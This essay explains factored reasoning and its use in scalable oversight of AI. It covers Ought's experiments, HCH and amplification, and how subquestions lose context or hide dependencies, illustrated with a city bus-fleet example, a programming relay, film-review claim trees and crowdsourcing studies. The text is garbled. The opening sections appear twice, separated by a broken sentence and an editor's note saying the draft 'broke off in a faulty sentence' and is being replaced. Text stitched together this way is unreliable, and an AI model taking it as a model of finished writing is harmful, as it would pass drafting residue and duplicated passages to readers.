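# Lost context and hidden dependencies between subquestions in factored reasoning

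## What is factored reasoning, and what can a subquestion leave behind?

Factored reasoning is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, answering those separately, and combining the answers. Each subquestion is answered by a person or a separate call to a language model, with little or no access to the rest of the problem. Much of the early research on the method comes from Ought, a non-profit that studied it under the name "factored cognition". Several plans for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors depend on the method. Its central difficulty is that a subquestion can leave out information from the larger question that the person or model needs to answer it.

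### The tree of questions

*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You could do a fair amount of looking up, calculating and weighing, but you probably couldn't answer a question from a field of physics you had never heard of, because you would run out of time before you had learned enough. Now suppose you can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who are as capable and motivated as you are. Each copy has only 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that you get its answer immediately. Each copy can then delegate to 100 copies of its own, and so on. After three rounds, the bottom row has a million copies, which together have done about 250,000 hours of work, though none has worked for more than 15 minutes. Ought asks what such a system could do, and which tasks, if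 any, it could not.

The arrangement forms a tree with the root question at the top. Each person or model call that handles one question is a node, and a subquestion together with everything asked below it is a branch. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of computing 351 × 5019. The person at the root asks one helper for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950, has a third add these two numbers to the remaining 5019, and reports 1,761,669. Splitting the problem up is decomposition, and combining the subanswers into an answer to the question above is recomposition. A node can also delegate part of the recomposition, as the root does here with the third helper.

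A node's context is all the information available to it when it answers. The helper who worked out 300 × 5019 had one line of context, which was enough because the product doesn't depend on who asks or why. A subquestion is self-contained if someone can answer it correctly without knowing the wider task. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* gives the example of reading three sentences and reporting whether the first two imply the third. Ought then asks whether enough short, mostly context-free tasks, combined in the right way, could solve any cognitive problem at arbitrarily high quality. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that they could not. If they could, any task that now takes a person years of learning could also be done without that learning.

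Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an idealised version of the tree called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of perfect imitations of themselves, who can consult further imitations, with no limit on the number of calls. Nobody can run such a tree, and iterated amplification is an attempt to approximate it by training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses Amplifyᴴ(X) to denote a system made of a human expert H and several copies of a model X. To answer a question, H picks a useful subquestion, X answers it, H picks another, and after a fixed number of these H composes the final answer. The researchers then train X to predict the whole system's answers. As X improves, so does the system that uses it, which gives X better answers to learn from in the next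 round. If all goes well, X alone ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. Training discards the tree, and X may well reach its answers in a quite different way.

### Why oversight research wants small pieces

Some questions are so hard that the person asking can neither answer them nor judge the answers others give. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because it will save money and time overall within ten years. The asker knows too little to pick between them, and may have no reason to trust either. But if two experts disagree about which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, the asker can easily tell who is right by reading the posts. Questions such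 as "What factors should I consider?" fall between these two cases, because the asker cannot judge the answers directly but can judge them using answers to simpler questions.

Ought calls this scheme factored evaluation, and later tried it with human participants. A judge who cannot choose between two answers asks a subquestion, a new judge takes up that subquestion without seeing the rest, and the process continues until a judge can decide using only local information. A local check is a judgment of one step of the reasoning, made without seeing the rest. The hope is that many easy local checks can replace the one check of the whole answer that nobody can make.

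The general problem is known as scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether a bounded overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using substantially fewer resources. The problem also arises in training. Christiano and his co-authors mention economic policy and the security of a large computer network as tasks "beyond human scale", because no single person can judge whether a system is doing them well and long-run results arrive too slowly to learn from. If people can judge the pieces, the pieces can supply the missing training signal.

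That motive is still current. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One possible remedy they name is to split such tasks into subtasks that are easier to supervise, though they have reservations about the step that recombines the results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed at all.

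### What isolation buys, and what it costs

Ought deliberately kept the steps of reasoning separate. Andreas Stuhlmüller, its chief executive, posting as stuhlmueller, explained that Ought wanted written reasoning that is legible, complete, and causally responsible for the conclusion. He said that breaking it into steps that don't share the larger context is a way to enforce the last two. If each step can draw only on the text it is given, the record contains everything task-specific that went into the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning without such breaks offers less assurance, since it may have chosen its answer for reasons it didn't write down. In a later tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, Ought contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps of reasoning, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only final results. Ought considers factored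 cognition a prerequisite for the kind of explicit reasoning that people can supervise.

Isolation also keeps the work in each step small, since a checker reads a few lines instead of a whole file. And it limits how far problems can spread, because a node can affect distant parts of the tree only through its parent.

The drawback is that a node may lack information it needs. Ought's early taxonomy describes a tree in which every participant does their best with the context they have and takes no action that looks like a mistake locally. The computation as a whole still goes wrong, and nobody notices because nobody can see the big picture. Ought assumes that the workers are well motivated and share the same background knowledge, but their limited time and context are enough to cause the problem.

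Christiano and his co-authors also concede that dividing an interesting problem into pieces and solving them independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They reply that amplification does not require an efficient division. The subanswers only have to provide some improvement, because a model can still learn from a team that does 10 percent better than a single copy of it. This is a fair defence of decomposition as a source of training data. It is a weaker defence when a judge has to approve or reject a particular answer, since a combined answer can be better than an unaided guess and still be wrong.

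### Four losses in one question

The council of an imaginary city asks: "Can the city replace its 100 diesel buses with electric ones by 2032 for at most 60 million?" A node at the root might send out these subquestions:

- How much would the electric buses cost?
- How much would the charging equipment cost?
- Do the technical documents on file reveal any obstacle?
- Could manufacturers deliver the buses by 2032?

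These subquestions are sensible, but when sent out in this form they can omit the meaning of terms, the purpose of the answer, the constraints and choices that several branches share, and evidence that matters only when combined.

A subquestion can leave behind the intended meaning of a term. Suppose that 30 of the 100 buses belong to a private company that runs some routes under contract. The node that prices the vehicles counts only the other 70, because the company buys its own. The node that prices the charging equipment counts all 100, because they all park at the city's depot overnight. Both readings of "the buses" are defensible, but the parent adds the cost of 70 buses to the cost of charging equipment for 100, and the mismatch isn't visible in either figure. Christiano and his co-authors offer a similar example, a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. In it, "cost"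 appears both among the things that matter to groups of riders, where it presumably means fares, and as the heading for what the project costs the city, so a node that receives only the word has to guess which is meant.

A subquestion can leave out its purpose even when every term is clear. Suppose a helper is asked "What does an electric bus cost?" and correctly replies that prices run from 400,000 to 700,000. For 100 buses, that is 40 to 70 million. The council's limit falls in the middle of that range, so the reply doesn't show whether the council can afford the buses. If the council had set aside 100 million for vehicles, the same reply would have been enough. How precise the estimate must be depends on the root question, which the helper has not seen. Ought told its workers to "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you", and the taxonomy includes a case where the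 worker cannot tell which unit of measurement would be most helpful.

Some constraints and choices also belong to more than one branch. Buses can charge overnight at the depot, which requires large batteries, or at the roadside during the day, which allows small ones. Suppose the node pricing vehicles assumes depot charging without stating it and picks a model with a large battery, while the node pricing chargers assumes roadside charging and plans fast chargers along the routes. Each scheme is workable, but the combined cost includes both large batteries and the equipment that would have made them unnecessary. The shared budget causes a different problem. One node, asked whether the vehicles fit within 60 million, answers yes because they cost 48 million. Another, asked the same about the chargers, answers yes because they cost 18 million. The total is 66 million, but the parent can't work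 that out unless the nodes return the figures.

Finally, some evidence means little until someone combines it with other evidence. The node in charge of the technical documents gives each document to a different helper and asks whether it reveals any obstacle. One helper reads a letter from the grid operator giving the capacity of the depot's connection as 4 megawatts. Another reads a supplier's data sheet listing the power draw of each depot charger as 60 kilowatts. A hundred chargers running at once would need 6 megawatts, 50% more than the connection can carry. Neither document mentions a problem, so both helpers correctly report that they found none.

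A hidden dependency is a relation between two subquestions that affects their correct answers but is stated in neither. The cost of the vehicles depends on the charging method another node assumes, and the significance of the grid operator's letter depends on a data sheet that someone else has. The multiplication had no such relations, so its parts could be solved separately. Ought let nodes look further through pointers, short references that a node can open to read text held elsewhere, but a node has to suspect that something is missing before it looks.

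### Lost context and plain error

A helper can also make a simple mistake. Asked for the list price that a named manufacturer publishes for a named model, a helper might copy 480,000 as 840,000. The question is well posed, its answer doesn't depend on who wants it or why, and a second helper with the same context would probably catch the error. Repeating the question helps much less when the helpers lack necessary context. Ten careful helpers may all read the grid operator's letter and answer that it reveals no obstacle.

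This suggests a rough test for missing context, which is whether a careful helper's answer changes after seeing the root question and the neighbouring branches. With that context, the list price stays at 480,000, but the price range narrows, the choice of battery now depends on the choice of charger, and the reader of the letter asks how much power the chargers draw.

A bad split is a different problem. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes an example from a system in which one language model plans a search and another carries it out. The task is to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, so the right plan is to look up his father and then his father's mother. A small model in the planning role instead produced the subquestion "Who was Hugh's mother?" The error was in the plan, not the search. The subquestion is self-contained, and anyone who compares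 it with the root question can see that it is the wrong one to ask. The same comparison would reveal no fault in the council's four subquestions.

Lost context is, in a sense, bad splitting too. A careful enough parent would have specified the fleet, the precision and the charging method, and would have asked somebody to compare the grid connection with the chargers. Much practical advice about decomposition amounts to this. But the parent would have to know in advance which details would matter. People tend to find out while pricing buses that the charging method affects the choice of battery, and by then the person who finds out is a node with no view of the other branches.

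Bowkis and her co-authors would be a misdescription of a team led by Aleksandr Bowkis, so

 

The draft above broke off in a faulty sentence. This is the complete section, which replaces it.

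## What is factored reasoning, and what can a subquestion leave behind?

Factored reasoning is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, answering those separately, and combining the answers. Each subquestion is answered by a person or a separate call to a language model, with little or no access to the rest of the problem. Much of the early research on the method comes from Ought, a non-profit organisation that studied it under the name "factored cognition". Several plans for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors depend on it. The main difficulty is that a subquestion, when separated from the larger question, can lose information needed to answer it.

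### The tree of questions

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could answer many questions that take some looking up, calculating and weighing, but probably none from a field of physics you have never heard of, because you would run out of time before you had learned enough. The thought experiment then lets you delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself during those 15 minutes. The copies are as capable and motivated as you are, and they also have only 15 minutes of subjective time, but they run so fast that you get their answers at once. Each copy also gets 100 copies of its own, and so on. After three rounds, the bottom row holds a million copies, and the whole system has done about 250,000 hours of work in stretches of no more than 15 minutes. Ought asks what such a system could do, and which tasks, if any,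 it could not.

The arrangement forms a tree with the root question at the top. Each person or model call that handles one question is a node, and a subquestion together with everything asked below it is a branch. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the example of computing 351 × 5019. The person at the root asks one helper for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950, has a third helper add these two numbers to the remaining 5019, and reports 1,761,669. Splitting the problem up is called decomposition, and combining the subanswers into an answer to the question above is called recomposition. A node can also delegate part of the recomposition, as the person at the root does here with the addition.

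A node's context is everything it can see when it answers. The helper who worked out 300 × 5019 had only one line of context, which was enough because the product doesn't depend on who asks for it or why. A subquestion is self-contained if someone can answer it correctly without knowing the wider task. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* gives a verbal example, in which someone reads three sentences and reports whether the first two imply the third. Ought then asked whether enough short, mostly context-free tasks, combined in the right way, could solve any cognitive problem at arbitrarily high quality. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that they could not. If they could, any task that now takes a person years of learning would also be possible without that learning.

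Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the name HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", to an idealised version of the tree. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of perfect imitations of themselves, who can consult further imitations, with no limit on the number of calls. Nobody can run such a tree, so iterated amplification tries to approximate it by training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a system called Amplifyᴴ(X), made of a human expert H and several copies of a model X. Given a question, H picks a useful subquestion, X answers it, and H picks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H composes the final answer. The researchers then train X to predict the whole system's answers. As X improves, so does the system that contains it, which gives X better answers to learn from in the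 next round. If all goes well, X alone eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. Training discards the tree, and X may well reach its answers in a quite different way.

### Why oversight research wants small pieces

Sometimes a person can neither answer a question nor judge other people's answers to it. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because it will make up for the money and time spent on it over ten years. The asker knows too little to pick between them and may have no reason to trust either. But the asker can easily settle a smaller dispute, such as which of two experts has correctly listed the factors discussed in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, by reading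 the posts. Questions like "What factors should I consider?" fall between these two levels of difficulty. The asker can't judge answers to them directly, but can do so with the help of answers to simpler questions.

Ought calls this scheme factored evaluation and tested it with human participants. A judge who cannot choose between two answers asks a subquestion, which a new judge considers without seeing the rest. This repeats until a judge can make the choice using only local information. A local check is a judgment of one step of the reasoning, made without seeing the rest. The hope is that many easy local checks can replace the single check of the whole answer that nobody can make.

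Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether a bounded overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using substantially fewer resources. The problem also arises in training. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale", because no single person can judge whether a system is doing them well and long-run results arrive too slowly to learn from. If people can judge the pieces of such a task, their judgments can supply the missing training signal.

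That motive is still current. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One candidate remedy they name is splitting tasks into subtasks that are easier to supervise, though they have reservations about recombining the results. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed at all.

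### What isolation buys, and what it costs

Ought deliberately broke reasoning into steps that do not share the larger context. Its chief executive, posting as stuhlmueller, explained that Ought wanted written reasoning to be legible, complete, and causally responsible for the conclusion, and that separating the steps is a way to enforce the last two. If each step can use only the text it is given, the written record contains all the task-specific information that went into the answer. There is less assurance of this when a model writes out its reasoning in one long run, because its answer may depend on reasons it did not write down. A later Ought tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps of reasoning, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final results.

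Isolation also keeps the work in each step small, since a checker reads a few lines instead of a whole file. And it limits how far problems can spread, because a node can affect distant parts of the tree only through its parent.

The drawback is that a node may lack information it needs. Ought described this problem early, using the example of a tree in which every participant does their best with the context they have and takes no action that looks like a mistake locally. The computation as a whole still goes wrong, and nobody notices because nobody can see the big picture. Ought assumed that the workers are well motivated and share the same background knowledge, but their limited time and context are enough to cause the problem.

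Christiano and colleagues also concede that dividing an interesting problem into pieces and solving them independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They reply that amplification does not require an efficient division, only subanswers that help at all. The model can still learn from a team that does 10 percent better than a single copy of it. This is a fair defence of decomposition as a source of training data. It is a weaker defence when a judge has to approve or reject a particular answer, since a combined answer can be better than an unaided guess and still be wrong.

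### Four losses in one question

The council of an imaginary city asks: "Can the city replace its 100 diesel buses with electric ones by 2032 for at most 60 million?" A node at the root might send out these subquestions:

- How much would the electric buses cost?
- How much would the charging equipment cost?
- Do the technical documents on file reveal any obstacle?
- Could manufacturers deliver the buses by 2032?

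Each subquestion is sensible, but when they are sent out in this form, they can lose the meaning of terms, the purpose of the answer, the constraints and choices that several branches share, and evidence that matters only in combination.

Even the word "buses" can be read in two ways. Suppose that 30 of the 100 buses belong to a private company that runs some routes under contract. The node that prices the vehicles counts only 70, because the company buys its own. The node that prices the charging equipment counts all 100, because they all park at the city's depot overnight. Both readings are defensible, but the parent adds the two costs together and cannot tell from the figures that they cover different numbers of buses. Christiano and colleagues sketch a similar case, a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. They use "cost" both for something that matters to groups of riders,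 where it presumably means fares, and as the heading for what the project costs the city, so a node that receives only the word has to guess which is meant.

A subquestion can leave out its purpose even when every term is clear. Suppose a helper is asked "What does an electric bus cost?" and correctly replies that prices run from 400,000 to 700,000. For 100 buses, that gives 40 to 70 million. The council's limit falls within that range, so the answer is useless. If the council had set aside 100 million for vehicles, the same reply would have settled the matter. How precise the estimate must be depends on the root question, which the helper has not seen. Ought wanted its workers to "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you", but its examples include a worker who cannot tell which unit of measurement would be most helpful.

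Some constraints and choices affect more than one branch. Buses can charge overnight at the depot, which requires large batteries, or at the roadside during the day, which allows small ones. The node pricing vehicles assumes depot charging without stating it and picks a model with a large battery. The node pricing chargers assumes roadside charging and plans fast chargers along the routes. Each plan is workable on its own, but the combined plan pays for both large batteries and the roadside chargers that would have made them unnecessary. The budget causes a different problem. One node is asked whether the vehicles fit within 60 million, finds that they cost 48 million, and answers yes. Another is asked the same about the chargers, finds that they cost 18 million, and also answers yes. The total is 66 million, but the parent can calculate this only if it receives the figures along with the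 answers.

Also, some evidence means little until someone combines it with other evidence. The node in charge of the technical documents gives each document to a different helper and asks whether it reveals any obstacle. One helper reads a letter from the grid operator stating that the depot's connection can carry 4 megawatts. Another reads a supplier's data sheet stating that each depot charger draws 60 kilowatts. A hundred chargers running at once would need 6 megawatts, more than the connection can carry. Neither document mentions a problem, so both helpers truthfully report that they found none.

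A hidden dependency is a relation between two subquestions that affects the right answers to them but that neither of them states. The cost of the vehicles depends on the charging method that another node has in mind, and the significance of the grid operator's letter depends on a data sheet that someone else has. The multiplication had no hidden dependencies, so its parts could be solved separately. Ought did give nodes pointers, which are short references that a node can open to read text held elsewhere, but a node has to suspect that something is missing before it looks.

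### Lost context and plain error

A helper can also simply make a mistake. For example, a helper asked for a named manufacturer's published list price for a named model might copy 480,000 as 840,000. The question is well posed, its answer does not depend on who wants it or why, and a second helper with the same context would probably catch the error. Asking more helpers is much less useful when the subquestion has lost context. If ten careful helpers are each given the grid operator's letter and asked whether it reveals an obstacle, all ten may say no.

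This suggests a rough test, which is to show a careful helper the root question and the neighbouring branches and see whether the answer changes. The list price stays at 480,000, but the price range narrows, the choice of battery now depends on the choice of charger, and the reader of the letter asks how much power the chargers draw.

Sometimes the parent asks the wrong subquestion. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a system in which one language model plans a search and another carries it out. In one example, the task is to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The right plan is to look up his father and then his father's mother. A small model in the planning role asked for Hugh's mother instead, and the searching model was not at fault. "Who was Hugh's mother?" is self-contained, and anyone who compares it with the root question can see that it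 leads to the wrong side of the family, whereas the same comparison would reveal no problem with the council's four subquestions.

Lost context is, in a sense, bad planning too. A careful enough parent would have specified the fleet, the precision and the charging method, and would have asked somebody to compare the grid connection with the chargers. But the parent would have to know in advance which details were going to matter. People tend to find out that the charging method affects the choice of battery while they are pricing buses, and by then whoever is answering that subquestion can't see the other branches.

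Bowkis and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing how researchers might judge whether an AI system is safe. Individual research results can be wrong, but results that are correct within their stated uncertainty can also mislead if the uncertainties are correlated and whoever combines them gets the correlation wrong. For example, both of the city's cost estimates may rest on the same assumed exchange rate, each with an accurate margin of error. A parent that treats the two margins as independent will expect the errors to partly cancel out, but if the currency falls, both estimates will be too low.

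## What happened when people worked on isolated pieces of a problem?

Researchers have run experiments in which people work on small pieces of a problem that none of them takes in as a whole. Ought ran one on computer programming and another on judging arguments about film reviews. A few years earlier, crowdsourcing researchers, who hire many people online to do small tasks, had met the same difficulty and tried to give each worker some view of the whole. People in these experiments often went wrong because they lacked context, but they also made many mistakes that more context would not have prevented.

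### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought asked volunteers to write programs in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles solved by writing short programs. A simple one asks how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. New players continued in the same way until someone's program produced the right answer.

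The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four. This result is better than it sounds, because Ought thought that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone, and the problems got an average of only 72 minutes each. Fifteen of them had at most five players, so they got at most 50 minutes. Another counts as unsolved although the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001. Ought thought afterward that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work, but it did not rigorously compare the two.

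A relay player could read everything that earlier players had written, which a node in a tree cannot do, but the reading could take so long that a newcomer had no time left to work. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything the others had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, this player needed the full ten minutes just to read the problem and the notes.

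In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but when the last player finished, one line of their program still wrongly set the first digit of a number to "false" in a row of true-or-false values. To find a bug like this, a player often has to understand both what the problem asks and how the program works, and the problem was too big and complex for anyone to do that in ten minutes. Another player would probably not have helped, because they too would have had to start reading from the beginning.

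Some habits helped. Players began to label their notes with square brackets and strike through dead ends, so that later players could decide what to skip. On one problem, several players used their turns to tidy the notes and write out clear next steps. The player who had encountered the ten-page document felt most useful when somebody had left a specific task. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. That is close to a self-contained subquestion, because a programmer can write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

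The project's leader similarly concluded that it was best to decide first what each subtask must return to whoever requested it. The person doing the subtask then has less to guess, and the results are easier to combine. He also wanted software that would let players hide details from their successors, because newcomers to a long document had no idea where to look. He thought there wasn't much to conclude about whether people can solve hard problems this way, because the problems, the teams or the software might have been to blame. Ought did not continue the relay. In 2019 it ran experiments with Mosaic, a tool that shows each person one node of a tree and hides the rest.

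### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), Ought tested factored evaluation on claims about film reviews. An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert review and wrote a root claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the deepest arguments, several subclaims supported the root claim, and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert chose quotes from the same review to rebut each step.

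Each judge saw only one step and did not see the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true, assuming all the subclaims were true. Ought called this structure a claim tree and compared three depths. At depth 0 the judges saw only the root claim, at depth 1 they saw the root claim with quotes, and at depth 2 the tree had subclaims between the root claim and the quotes.

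Ought combined the judgments with a weakest-link rule, which accepts the root claim only if every step in the tree passes. At least four people judged each step, and the step passed if a percentile of their estimates met a threshold. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges the most influence. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at any threshold above that.

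The experts produced trees for 51 reviews, and 49 of these had enough judgments to analyse, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. Judges who saw only the root claim gave a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

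| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would score 0.51, so the judges at depths 1 and 2 got some information from the steps. There is little sign that the extra layer of subclaims helped. The published counts amount to 33 right answers out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2, and Ought says the results don't show whether the two differ significantly. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because the judges of root claims at depth 2 saw up to 400 characters of subclaims, while the judges at depth 1 saw 200 characters of quotes.

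Ought also chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, and the results depend heavily on them. At depth 2, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gives an accuracy of 0.59, and the median with a threshold of 75% gives 0.55. The setting in the table accepts a tree only if almost nobody who judged any of its steps gave an estimate below 23%. The result of this rule depends on how many people judged each step, because the lowest of ten estimates tends to be lower than the lowest of four, and Ought didn't hold that number constant. So 0.69 describes how well Ought could fit the rule to these trees, and its accuracy on new trees is unknown.

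### When the whole review refutes the quote

One of the false claims, slightly simplified, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". Its author supported it with two quotes from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotes can reasonably take "kids" and "brats" to mean teenagers. But the reviewer was insulting immature people in their twenties, as other remarks in the review make clear, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate.

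Ought found the same pattern in many claims and described it with two probabilities. Let S be the claim, q a short quote and t the full text of the review. Then:

P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The claim is more likely than not given the quote alone, but very unlikely given the whole review. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favour, and 0.1 means odds of 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review has to shift the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. Sometimes one sentence can do that. But suppose the review contains four independent hints, each of which halves the odds. Someone who reads all four ends up with a probability of about 9%, while a judge who sees the quote and only one hint ends up at 43%, well above the 23% threshold in the table.

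The second expert had read the whole review and knew the claim was false, but could reply only with quotes, and the judges saw at most 200 characters of them. Ought says that a quote of perhaps 300 characters would have been enough in some cases. In others, the relevant context was scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters. The judges who accepted such a claim had not reasoned badly, because the evidence they saw made it probable.

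Ought suggests letting the second expert write a rebuttal, such as "these characters are adults," as a claim with its own supporting quotes. This seems likely to work for film reviews, which one person can read in a few minutes. But factored evaluation is meant for material too long for anyone to read, and it is less clear who would write the rebuttal in that case.

Scattered evidence also made true claims harder to defend. One review describes a series of small humiliations suffered by a woman called Ruth, such as a stranger in a bar giving away the plot of the book she is reading. No single sentence gives much indication of whether the film is good, though the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. An expert arguing that the reviewer liked the film therefore has no short passage to quote that shows it.

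### How much of the failure was lost context?

Ought reviewed each error, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the judges accepted and 12 true claims that they rejected. (Those 21 errors imply an accuracy of 0.57, but Ought reports 0.59 for this setting, so it apparently counted one tree differently in two places.) Most errors had several causes.

Ambiguous or figurative quotes contributed to three of the nine wrongly accepted claims, and Ought lists at least one other cause for each of the three. Two other problems each affected eight of the nine claims. Some steps were too complex for the judges, and judges often overlooked missing evidence. For example, one expert claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the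 reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them linked the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A careful judge could have spotted this gap without reading the review, since all the subclaims were on the screen, so I would not call it lost context, though the step is hard.

Of the 12 true claims that the judges rejected, six had evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree, as in the review about Ruth. Mistakes by the experts, such as writing vague claims or subclaims more specific than the evidence allowed, contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections. For several errors of both kinds, it was debatable whether the root claim was true or false.

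The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. For most steps, their average estimate of the probability that the claim was true was above 50%, even when the expert thought it was false. Missing context may explain part of the disagreement, because people who have to guess will guess differently. But Ought took the disagreement as a sign that the task was unclear, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

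A crowdsourcing experiment found a similar mixture of causes. In *Dropping the Baton*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) hired 325 online workers to solve a fictional terrorist plot adapted from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. The workers had to find the target of a bombing, which was the New York Stock Exchange. Ten of the 15 documents were relevant and five were misleading. Some workers rated the documents for relevance, others extracted facts from the relevant ones, and further groups sorted the facts by location, picked the likeliest location and wrote up the conclusion. All knew the root question, the names of the four terrorists, and the date, time and weapon of the attack.

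Some errors came directly from missing context. Two relevant documents referred to the terrorists by aliases explained in a different document, so workers who saw one document at a time rated both as irrelevant. Other errors had nothing to do with missing context. One worker misread dates and concluded that events before the attack had happened after it. Another proposed a carpet shop as the target because explosives were there until 26 April, although the instructions gave the date of the attack as 30 April. One typed "goode" as the explanation for a rating, and another noticed that a document showed how the terrorists might have paid for the attack but marked it as irrelevant because it didn't name a location.

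Li and colleagues also gave some workers correct material of their own in place of the earlier workers' output. Workers at the last stage who received a correct set of facts wrote accounts that connected all six key facts. In the main run, which relied on earlier workers' output, the final account contained one of the six. So most of the problems arose before the last stage.

### Giving each worker a view of the whole

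An obvious remedy for missing context is to show workers more of the material. Li and colleagues tried this by giving workers one item at a time, three items or all of them. At the first stage, workers who saw one document at a time found seven of the ten relevant documents, those who saw three found nine, and those who saw all 15 found all ten. Only workers with the larger batches found the one document about the stock exchange. But the workers who saw all 15 also accepted four of the five misleading documents, while those who saw one at a time accepted two. One worker connected a phone call from the Netherlands with Dutch passports that belonged to a different crime.

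At the next stage, the information about the stock exchange was lost again because none of the workers recorded it, so nobody could name the exchange later. Those who read one document at a time extracted 16 facts, those with three extracted 12, and those with the whole set extracted seven and ignored five relevant documents. The final answers were the state of New York; Springfield, Virginia; and a flat in Queens listed as the address for two of the terrorists' aliases.

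These numbers come from one mystery, and some come from very few people. Only three workers rated the full set of documents, and two of them gave careless explanations for every document. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the relay, where players had access to everything but many could make little use of it.

*Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) asked workers to rate the importance of each scene in a film and a short story in order to condense the whole work. In the story, *Hard Feelings* by Barbara D'Amato, two police officers find a man in a burning flat. The female officer says he was cold and already dead, but the male officer says he was still warm, and their superiors suspect that they left him to die. The male officer had just been packing snow onto another man's burns, so the body felt warm to his cold hands. It felt cold to the female officer because her hands were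 hot from feeling her way along a wall. Someone who reads the snow scene alone has little reason to think that the snow matters.

Verroios and Bernstein cut the story into 29 passages. Workers summarised four passages each, and other workers combined the summaries three at a time until a single summary covered the whole story. New workers then worked back down the tree. They read the summaries that led from the top to their own part, described the most important event in each item below, and rated it from 1 to 7. The researchers scaled the ratings so that no scene could score higher than the part of the story it belonged to. If a part had a score of 0.5 and a worker rated its three scenes 3, 3 and 6, the scenes scored 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

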